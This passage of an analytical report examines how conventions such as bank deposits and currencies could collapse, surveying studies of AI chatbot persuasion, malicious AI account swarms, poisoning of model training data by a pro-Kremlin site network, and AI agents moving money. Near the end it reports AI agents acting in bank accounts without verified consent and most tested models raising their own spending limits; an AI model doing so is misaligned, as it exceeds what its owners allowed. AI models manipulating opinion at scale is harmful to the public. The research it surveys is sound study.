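An experiment in Saudi Arabia avoided this problem by measuring opinion first. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men in Riyadh and asked them in private whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed. The economists told a random half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside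 the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. The difference in how many wives had found such a job was too small to be reliable.

The men only needed to learn what their neighbours thought about women's work; their own opinions did not have to change. Each man learned the figure privately, so correcting a mistaken belief about the majority can work without a public announcement. A false figure might have worked as well for a while, but a man who acted on it would have found out when his neighbours disapproved, so a campaign that invents a hidden majority is much weaker than one that reveals a real one.

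### What to look for in a given case

The conventions that collapsed quickly shared several features, and a convention that lacks most of them is much less likely to collapse. The table compares three cases.

| Feature | Uninsured deposits at a weak bank | An army during a coup | Banknotes in a calm year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of leaving | A few minutes on a telephone | Small if the coup succeeds, ruinous if it fails | New price lists and lost customers |
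| Reward for leaving first | Full repayment | Perhaps a post in the new government | None |
| Existing wish to leave | Strong once losses are public | Depends on pay and grievances | Weak |
| Signal that everyone sees | Share price, queues | National broadcast | Central bank announcement |
| Rivals who can answer | Regulators and other banks | The government, if it still has a channel | Every shop that takes the notes |

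The reward for leaving first matters most, because it lets people leave without expecting a majority to follow. A depositor who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a run may withdraw at once if she loses almost nothing by doing so, but a shopkeeper who sees the same chance that others will refuse the notes keeps taking them. During rapid inflation, the notes will buy less tomorrow, so the shopkeeper gains by getting rid of them today, and the currency begins to resemble the deposits.

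For a bank, the published accounts are a good place to start, followed by the share of deposits above the insurance limit and how long a withdrawal takes. For a coup, it helps to know which ranks have grievances and whether the government could still communicate with the army if it lost the main broadcaster. It is harder to find out whether people want to leave a convention when saying so is dangerous.

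One method is the list experiment. Researchers show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". They ask how many statements each person agrees with, but not which ones. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in a study published in 2024. More than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimates from the list experiments were between 50 and 70 per cent.

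The method needs large samples. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one, an experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. People may also still lie if they suspect someone can identify their answers.

Researchers can also observe what people do when dissent carries a small risk. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law, then let them send the government their views. Videos critical of the law raised the share sending opposing comments by 6.6 percentage points, and nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8, from a base of about 11 per cent. This measure is more convincing than a poll answer, but it mostly picks up dissent that people consider fairly safe.

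To measure expectations, *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes surveys that ask people separately what they think is right, what they expect others to do and what they expect others to approve of, with payment for accurate guesses. The gap between what people privately want and what they think others want is a rough measure of how much a public signal can change. That gap was large in Riyadh, but it is close to zero for the convention of which side of the road to drive on.

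Even a perfect survey of private opinion could not have distinguished Kuran's two societies, because people in both might dislike the regime equally and differ only in how many others must protest before they join. People often don't know how many they would need until they have to decide. A survey can show that a convention is vulnerable, but not when it will collapse or whether a particular broadcast would be enough.

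Remembering only the signals that worked makes the danger look greater than it is. Roughly half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, and most of the American banks that suffered a run survived it. Citing the Berlin Wall as proof that one announcement can overturn a convention leaves out the announcements that people ignored, which history books record much less often.

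## How far conversation with an AI system changes minds and actions

A chatbot, a program that uses an AI language model to hold a conversation, can answer a person's objections, which a national broadcast cannot do. But it talks to one person at a time and nobody else hears, while a broadcast reaches everyone at once. Mercier thinks people are most stubborn when they cannot argue back, so a campaign that lets them argue might persuade more of them than leaflets and advertisements do. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on more than 100,000 people.

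### From a tie with people to a win over debaters

Early results suggested that AI added little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor conversing with the reader clearly beat a generic message. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Four of the seven tested only a single written message, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they used.

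The first very large test of conversation was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, usually for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that nobody tried to persuade. Four large commercial models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it by about 10 points in conversation and about 7 with a 200-word message.

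Telling the models about the person they were talking to made them less than a point more persuasive. Extra training for persuasiveness raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a far larger commercial model, so a campaigner would not need the most advanced model.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports a companion set of trials held during real elections, in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates. The American trial had 2,306 participants, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. On a 100-point scale of preference, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according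 to the news service Science in Poland. The share of participants who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. People there were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if the chatbot had argued for him than if it had argued for his rival. These figures combine the effects of arguing for each side, so a single conversation had a smaller effect. In Canada, for example, the chatbot that argued for Mark Carney raised his share by 5 points.

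*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) showed some participants a campaign advertisement for comparison, which neither of the studies above did. It also measured the share of people who supported a policy, which is easier to compare with a tipping threshold than an average rating is. Chatbots raised the share who favoured cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Chatbots moved 13.6 per cent of people against a minimum wage increase, while an advertisement in an earlier study moved an estimated 5.9 per cent.

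Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled, motivated human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and earned larger bonuses the more persuasive they were relative to the AI. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the paper's first two studies reliably beat the average AI result.

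### Why the AI won

In those trials the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers brought 43 debaters back for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but chance could explain the gain, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' typical speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

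The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 kinds of persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 per cent. Whether participants felt a persuader had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how much of what it told them was false.

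This weakens the claim that people check what they hear, because in these conversations they mostly could not. The conversations were about public policies, and few participants could have tested 37 claims in 15 minutes. A shopkeeper who hears from a chatbot that the bakery next door refuses the old notes has only one claim to test, and she can walk over to check it.

### Opinions and actions moved separately

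To leave a convention, people have to act as well as agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk for about seven minutes with chatbots that tried to get them to sign a real petition, for causes including nuclear disarmament, protecting trees and child poverty. To count as signing, people had to go to a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. People the chatbots tried to persuade were more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second.

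The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first trial, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, the usual margins of error include true correlations up to about 0.55 in the first trial and 0.79 in the second, so these figures alone do not rule out a link.

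Better evidence comes from comparing the researchers' instructions to the chatbots. Telling them to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Letting the chatbot draw on all seven other strategies, which included getting people to plan when and how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points.

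Opinions also shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but Lin and colleagues' American trial had a similar result. Chatbots that argued for a candidate made that candidate's supporters say they were about 2.5 points more likely to vote, but did not make the other candidate's supporters say they were less likely to.

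An AI campaign may therefore be better at mobilising hidden dissent than at creating it. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 40 per cent of whom privately want the government gone, and chatbots reach 5 per cent of all adults. If the chatbots persuade one in five of the dissenters they reach to act, 200,000 more people will act. That is only 0.4 per cent of adults, too few to displace a currency. But under Kuran's theory of preference falsification, a visible crowd of that size could bring out others who had been hiding their views.

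One in five is much too high an estimate for a protest, because signing a petition to protect trees takes a minute and carries no danger. The signer also has no reason to care whether anyone else signs. A citizen who would march only if others did needs to know whether they will, and she can't learn that from a persuasive argument alone.

### The same trials, calculated both ways

An optimistic estimate starts from the average effect in the debater trials, about 13 points. If chatbots held such conversations with 5 per cent of adults, the national average would move by 13 × 0.05, or 0.65 points. That is less than the immediate effect of a typical campaign advertisement on the people who watch it.

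Of the people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for, 48 per cent supported it after the conversation. When the persuaders were human, the figure was between 24 and 34 per cent, depending on the group of persuaders.

Some of that 48 per cent would have switched sides without the AI, because people near the middle of a scale can land on the other side when they answer again, even after a chat about something neutral. The paper mainly compares the AI with human persuaders, not with the control group that had the neutral chat. But every group of human persuaders moved opinion more than the neutral chat did, so the control group's share was presumably below 24 per cent. In that case, the AI converted between 24 and 48 per cent of opponents. Even the lower figure is above the persuasion rate for ten free weeks of *The Washington Post*.

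The table applies this range to a population in which 20 per cent already want to leave a convention and 80 per cent are against leaving. It assumes nobody changes their mind in the other direction. The last column assumes 14 per cent of the effect survives, as the researchers found when they resurveyed the same people about ten months later.

| Share of adults who have the conversation | In favour of leaving, just afterwards | In favour of leaving, ten months later |
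|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–22% | 20% |
| 25% | 25–30% | 21% |
| 50% | 30–39% | 21–23% |
| 100% | 39–58% | 23–25% |

If the conversation reaches everyone, the upper estimate passes a tipping threshold of 50 per cent but the lower one does not. If it reaches 5 per cent of people, both estimates are far below the threshold. How dangerous the conversation looks can therefore depend on how many people have it.

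The table also overstates the campaign's effect, because it counts opinions rather than actions. If only one in five of those in favour refused the old notes, 58 per cent in favour would mean about 12 per cent refusing, which is half the share a committed minority needs to overturn the convention when people remember 12 encounters. Even so, a campaign that converted half of its listeners would be unlike any human campaign on record. The optimistic argument therefore has to rest on how few people the chatbots reach, on rival persuaders and on how fast the effects fade, rather than on the claim that people are hard to persuade in conversation.

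### Whether people would have the conversation at all

Some researchers think reach will limit AI persuasion more than persuasive skill will. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in *Misinformation reloaded* that the bottleneck was reaching people, not producing content. In a footnote, they considered chatbots that befriend people on social media and then feed them falsehoods, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative at the moment".

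Ben Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes the most general version of the argument. Tappin, who also worked on all three sets of Hackenburg's trials, points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Chen and colleagues' results fit this. Their chatbots were 1.5 times as persuasive as the video on immigration and about 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisement on the minimum wage. Either one would have persuaded more people than the chatbot if it had reached three times as many.

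In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits. They expect most people to keep following little political news even when AI is everywhere, and they think it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale.

Probably the most common mistake in reading the trials is to assume that people would be as attentive if they weren't paid. The debater trials paid participants about £12 an hour, required at least two exchanges and dropped people who failed an engagement check. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a stranger's political chatbot that long for nothing. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) reports that in Norway, the newspaper VG and the broadcaster TV2 both considered chatbots for the 2025 parliamentary election, but neither went ahead after user tests found little interest.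 A TV2 manager explained that a chatbot demands more of people than a page that presents what they need. VG launched a general chatbot, but removed it in March 2026 because too few people used it.

People now choose to talk to chatbots, though not to those of newspapers or campaigns. The debater paper reports that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and politics is among the subjects they raise. It also cites studies in which such conversations shifted people's political views although nobody had told the chatbot to persuade. In the 2025 trials, participants could have stopped after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they averaged seven.

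People may also become more willing to turn to chatbots as they use them. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that after a study of repeated chatbot use, participants found it more acceptable to seek advice and friendship from chatbots. The largest change was in how acceptable they found it to tell a chatbot intimate things about themselves.

Both sides can be right, because they are describing different chatbots. A campaign's own chatbot has to find people willing to talk to it. A general assistant already has users, but it argues for the campaign only if the campaign controls it, has influenced what it reads or has persuaded its owner. If a campaign lacks such influence, the evidence on reach is reassuring.

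A rich campaigner could pay people to have these conversations, as the researchers did. At £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80. Paying 5 per cent of the 50 million adults in the earlier example would cost £7 million, and paying all of them £140 million, not counting the cost of finding them. Even the larger sum is small next to the more than $15 billion that campaigns spent in the 2024 American election cycle. Many people would refuse, and those who accepted would wonder who was paying, but many governments could afford a campaign of this size.

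Evidence from the 2026 American midterm elections mostly concerns what voters could have encountered, not how it affected them. The debater paper cites reports that campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audits AI agents using five questions about the midterms and a pool of news articles built up from ones chatbots had cited in September. One article in the pool wrongly attributed views about the 9/11 attacks to Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate. The audit did not measure whether any voter was misled, and a voter could have found the same article through a search engine.

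### Rival persuaders and warnings

In most of these trials, nobody argued the other side to the participant. Outside the trials, opponents can use chatbots too. If a hostile chatbot argues against the old banknotes and the central bank's chatbot defends them, the two may largely cancel out, as rival campaigns do. But the central bank can respond only if it knows the hostile conversations are taking place, and private conversations are harder to notice than posters.

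A warning helps people resist an AI system's persuasion even when no one argues the other side. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that argued against their views. Some first read a short notice that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be one-sided. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent. It made no further difference to also tell people which side the chatbot would argue for. General trust in AI did not fall measurably, so the warning seems to have put people on guard against persuasion without making them reject the technology.

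A chatbot can persuade people even when they know it is trying to. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened to participants in Lin and colleagues' trials. Suspecting the chatbot of political bias may offer some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased.

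With a warning, the upper estimate at full reach in the table falls from 58 to about 40 per cent, if conversions fall in the same proportion as average attitudes. A campaign that needs a majority would then fail. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning moments before they talked, which is when it should work best. A notice that people saw in an app months earlier may have much less effect.

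### How much is left later

The trials disagree about how long the effects last, partly because they measured different things after different delays.

| What the AI changed | Delay | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British political issues (2025 trials) | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Preference between candidates (Lin and colleagues) | Over a month | About a third |
| Opinions on British policies (debater trials) | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
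| Donations to Save the Children (debater trials) | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The donations in the last row came from a separate study in which people could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

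By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed people's moral judgements, and that the changes held or grew over two weeks. Two weeks is short compared with ten months, but moral judgements are usually stable, so an increase in the effect this early is surprising.

Nobody yet knows what happens when people talk to the same chatbot regularly. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds 13 points and that 39 per cent of any gain is left a month later. The total would level off at about 21 points just after each conversation and 8 points just before the next. These figures are probably too high, because each conversation would have fewer fresh arguments to offer. Still, regular conversations could hold opinion well away from where it started, even though the effect of a single conversation fades.

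A chatbot's persuasive effect fades, which protects some conventions more than others. A shopkeeper decides again with every customer whether to accept a banknote, so a campaign against the currency has to keep her convinced until enough others also refuse it. But a depositor at a weak bank needs to believe the chatbot only long enough to move her money.

### An opinion on a policy is not an expectation about others

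The large trials all measured what people thought of a policy, a candidate or a cause, or whether they would sign a petition or donate, but none measured what participants expected other people to do. Someone who moves 13 points towards abolishing the old banknotes may still expect just as many shops to accept them on Monday. The trials therefore do not show how far a campaign could shift expectations. That effect could be smaller than the effect on opinions, or larger, since a person might resist arguments about money but believe a confident statement about her neighbours.

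In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue, state their position and estimate how far each party would agree with it. Participants then talked with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. After talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, people saw the opposing party as about 11 points closer to their own position if the chatbot had posed as a member of that party than if it had posed as a member of their own. Participants' own positions did not change.

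A short conversation with a single invented partisan can change what people think others believe while leaving their own views alone. That effect had disappeared at least four weeks later. But people who had talked with a dissenting member of their own party saw their party as 5.4 points further from their own position, and 3.9 points of that shift remained. If this holds elsewhere, doubts about one's own side may last longer than goodwill towards the other. That would matter for a regime that depends on its supporters believing they all agree.

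Even this experiment measured beliefs about other people's opinions, not beliefs about their behaviour. A direct test would ask shopkeepers what share of their customers they expect to refuse the old notes next week, have them talk to a chatbot that claims many will, ask them again, and then count how many shopkeepers refused a note.

Such a test would still miss what makes a public signal powerful, which is that people know others have heard it too. A shopkeeper who hears something from a chatbot doesn't know whether the baker has heard it. The CDs that Arias's staff gave to households in San Bartolomé Quialana had the same limitation and changed little, whereas neighbours could hear the programme together. A chatbot would be more like the programme if the shopkeeper knew that the baker consulted the same chatbot every morning and got the same answer.

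## Whether AI is still one source among many

If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot about the banknote rumour, then asks a baker who has put the same question to the same chatbot, she thinks she has a second source, but both answers came from the chatbot. The optimistic argument assumes that this is rare. It assumes that a campaign has one recognisable voice, that people check it against sources with different weaknesses, and that they take their time before acting. AI is changing all three, though so far at very different speeds.

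### Crowds with one operator

In the naming game, confederates indistinguishable from other players overturned an established name once they made up a quarter of the group. An operator with AI can create such confederates cheaply. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Baronchelli, who helped run the naming game, co-wrote the paper with 21 other researchers.

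Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated set text on a schedule, and platforms caught them because the accounts behaved too much alike. Accounts run by language models can vary their slang and posting hours.

A swarm plants a claim in many online communities at once, in the language of each, and its accounts like the posts that carry it. Readers then see agreement among people who seem unconnected. Schroeder and colleagues hold that people update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence, so readers move towards the apparent majority and some pass the claim on. A crowd's combined judgement is good only when its members judge independently, so each reader who copies the false majority also makes the real majority less informative. A swarm can therefore change what people expect of others without having to show that the old banknotes are bad.

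By the naming-game equation, with a memory of 12 encounters, about 320 false accounts would tip an online group with 1,000 real members, because they would make up 24.2 per cent of the total. But false accounts cannot deal with the shopkeeper in person. If she gives online exchanges the same weight as dealings in person, and half of her encounters are online, 48 per cent of the online ones would have to be with false accounts for them to reach the same share overall. If 30 per cent are online, the figure is 81 per cent. If less than 24 per cent are online, false accounts could not reach that share even if she met nobody else there.

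The evidence that AI swarms change behaviour is thin, and Schroeder and colleagues present their claims about harm as conditional. Their main historical case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation that ran an influence operation on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame the cost and slow pace of human operators, which AI could remove. That explains only part of the failure, because writing more posts would not be enough to reach users beyond that 1 per cent. A swarm would also have to get into communities where it has no followers, and they think AI systems that map social networks could help with that.

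The situation in October 2026 was less dramatic. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people working with AI to come first, with human strategists and local-language speakers providing judgement and credibility while software produces most of the content. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

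Their paper is about Africa, where an estimated 36 per cent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and where radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries surveyed. A swarm cannot reach most Africans directly, but it can reach journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio talk shows and conversation. This is the two-step flow that Lazarsfeld and Katz described, in which the media influence the public through opinion leaders, except that here the messages reaching the leaders are fake. By the time a claim is on the radio, listeners no longer have the clues that might have shown it was synthetic, and a correction posted online may never reach them.

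Two of the checks described earlier still work. One is to look at what people do. If 60 per cent of a town's shops refused the old notes, a shopper would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being able to spend them in ten shops chosen at random. A shopper who has just done so has good reason to ignore a thousand posts to the contrary. The other is to ask a personal acquaintance with first-hand knowledge, such as a supplier, since a swarm cannot change what his bank told him.

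Neither check helps much with claims about what people secretly think or will do next month, so a swarm could make a hated government look popular, or the reverse. Exposing the swarm may not undo the effect. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it leads people to doubt genuine voices too. Real dissenters find it harder to discover one another where nobody trusts online opinion.

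People can therefore still usually tell a real crowd from an imitation when they meet its members or see what those members do. This assumption is weakest in online groups whose members never meet. Investigators could show that it had failed more widely by tracing a false majority to one operator and finding that people in the places it targeted had changed their behavior while people in similar places had not. Counting false accounts or views would not be enough to show this.

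### One adviser for many people

Suppose the shopkeeper asks three people about the rumour, and each relies on a source that is wrong one time in ten. If the sources err independently, all three mislead her one time in a thousand. Now suppose that each of the three may instead have relied on the same AI assistant, which is also wrong one time in ten.

| Chance that each person relied on the shared assistant | Chance that all three are wrong |
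|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 10% |

The assistant is exactly as accurate as the sources it replaces, so each person is right as often as before. But the shopkeeper is up to a hundred times more likely to hear the same mistake from everyone.

Asking more people helps less than it seems to. If *n* people make estimates that are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

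*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. However many people she asks, the number cannot rise above 1/ρ.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, applied the same reasoning to markets in a speech on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his warning that traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, so a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets more widely. He added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

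A false crowd can also affect the shared adviser, because AI models are trained on text that can be manipulated. Schroeder and colleagues describe one such attempt. A pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that the sites are meant for the programs that collect text for AI models. If a false claim enters a model's training data this way, someone who reads the claim online and asks the model about it may get the same claim back as apparent confirmation.

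People get more similar answers when they use the same model. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that when separate copies of a language model could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A before they had exchanged anything. With a list of ten letters that left out A, copies of two models had no measurable preference, while copies of two others did. Groups of different models also tended to settle on different letters. In NewsGuard's test, only some of the chatbots repeated the invented story about President Macron. Different models evidently do not all make the same mistakes, although choosing a letter has no wrong answer and one news story is a very small test.

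A person judging a case can measure how much two assistants' errors overlap by asking both about 200 claims already known to be true or false. If each gets 10 per cent wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about two claims. If both are instead wrong on 12, the correlation between their errors is about 0.56, and by the formula the two count as about 1.3 independent sources. The claims should be of the kind at issue, such as whether local shops still take a note, because assistants may agree on capital cities simply by being right.

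The measurement has to cover people as well as models, specifically how many of the shopkeeper's contacts would ask an assistant before answering her and whether they would mention it.

A shared adviser can also stabilise a convention. If most of the town asks the same assistant and the assistant has an accurate report from the central bank, it can correct a false rumour for all of them within minutes. The correction may work better if everyone knows that the others have received it. But under the same arrangement, an error, or an instruction from whoever controls the assistant, would become something close to a public signal. Private conversations don't amount to a public signal today, partly because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next.

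For most people, AI still seems to be one source among several. Radio is the leading source in much of Africa, and the Norwegian newspaper VG withdrew its chatbot because too few readers used it. The assumption that AI is one source among several would be false in a town if most residents who said they had checked a false claim had used the same assistant, and if those who had used something else were right much more often.

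### Software that moves money for its owner

People keep conventions partly because changing takes effort. If two conventions are equally good and the switching cost is 0.2, shops adopt the new one when its share passes 60 per cent and return to the old one when that share falls below 40 per cent. Software that changed the till and the price list without effort from the owner would bring both thresholds close to 50 per cent. This would make the old convention easier to overturn, and a change that began with a false alarm easier to reverse.

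This has become a practical question for bank deposits. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user without asking about each step, could move savings between banks. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already described tools that would instantly reallocate deposits by rules the customer sets, based on factors such as the interest paid or how safe a bank seems. It raised the possibility that runs would become significantly more frequent.

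The debate in the autumn of 2026 began with *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, a note from the investment firm Apollo to its clients. It suggested that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash out of checking accounts, which pay an average of 0.1 per cent in America, and into accounts paying 3.3 to 5.0 per cent. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. International Business Times UK's *Economist Warns AI Could Trigger a Bank Run* (2026) pointed out that money could leave banks this way without any panic.

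A customer who moves her savings for a better rate gains regardless of what other depositors do, so her move does not reflect a change in what she expects of them, and "run" is a misleading word for it. Such moves would still hurt banks. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI agents put at risk $65 billion of the interest income banks earn on deposits.

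In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, his fourth speech on AI in a year, Barr (2026) worried about AI agents that react to signs of trouble. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which agents notice differences in yield or signals about a bank's stability and "autonomously move funds at high speed, potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". Banks and regulators would have too little time to respond. Barr also said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the bank could not verify that the customer had agreed.

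The bank example in the section on public signals gives an idea of how many agents would matter. The bank owes 90, holds 10 in cash and can sell its loans quickly only for a fifth less than they are worth. Suppose that agents control a third of the deposits and all withdraw at the same signal. The bank must pay out 30, so it uses all its cash and sells loans worth 25. It can then repay everyone else only if its loans were worth at least 85 at the start, compared with 80 if nobody withdrew and 100 if everybody did. The agents alone therefore endanger banks whose loans are worth between 80 and 85, and any human depositors who saw the money leaving and followed would widen the range.

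Bankers doubt that this will happen soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as obstacles. Vigna (2026) wrote in the same newspaper the next day, in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, that Apollo's economist might be slightly premature.

Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that by the end of October American banks were limiting what agents could do. Banks have a commercial reason to keep such limits, but Mukherjee thinks those that offer their own agents will keep customers that other banks lose. The limits also don't apply to money held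 elsewhere. Charles writes that AI programs have already made more than 138 million transactions through a payment system run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on another company's digital wallets.

Inertia protects a bank less than it seems to when customers use AI agents. A customer without an agent has to act each time a better rate or a worrying report appears, but a customer with one only has to give it permission once. After that, her inertia works against the bank, because she may not get round to withdrawing the permission. If an assistant she already uses offers the service as a default, even giving permission takes little effort.

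Agents could also make bank runs rarer. The IMF's list of rules a customer might set includes diversification. An agent could spread a company's cash across many banks, keeping each balance below the insurance limit, so that no single bank failure would threaten its deposits. A good agent might also read a bank's financial statements before moving money, and would be unlikely to confuse a bank in Minneapolis with one in Memphis.

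Whether AI agents calm a bank run or speed it up depends on how they respond to the same alarm, such as a wave of false account balances after a hack. A person may telephone the bank or wait for confirmation, as PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* observes, while an automated tool may simply carry out its instruction. Thousands of agents told to "leave if the safety score drops" would respond to such an alarm like one very large depositor.

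Simulation is one way to study this before it happens. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) built a simulation in which language models play the depositors and banks can process only a limited number of withdrawals at once. They point out that equilibrium theories explain why runs are possible but offer little guidance on how beliefs become coordinated in real time. The simulated depositors are probably better stand-ins for AI agents than for human customers.

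Most households have insured deposits and so have little reason to join a bank run, which makes the debate's focus on household savings odd. Companies hold the large uninsured balances, and Mukherjee expects treasury software vendors to add autonomous tools to their products. Someone judging a particular bank should ask how much of its uninsured money can be moved by software without a person's approval.

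Inertia still protects most deposits, since banks are keeping AI agents out and few customers have demanded otherwise. The clearest sign that this protection had failed would be a run in which withdrawals bunched within minutes of one signal and came from software instead of people logging in. A bank can check for this risk before a run, because agents that already move its customers' money at the same moments in ordinary weeks are likely to do so in a bad one.

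### Conventions among the agents themselves

Software that shops and pays for people also has to coordinate with other software, and conventions among AI agents may be much easier or much harder to overturn than those among people. Ashery and colleagues ran experiments in which groups of 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs and chose between two letters. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other.

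In groups of AI agents, the committed minority needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2 per cent figure came from groups of 48, so a single agent was enough. Groups of another model abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In the naming game with people, the minority needed was about a quarter.

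Testing one copy of a model would not have revealed this. Individual copies had no measurable preference between the two letters on their first choice. After two encounters they began to favour one, and the group amplified that preference.

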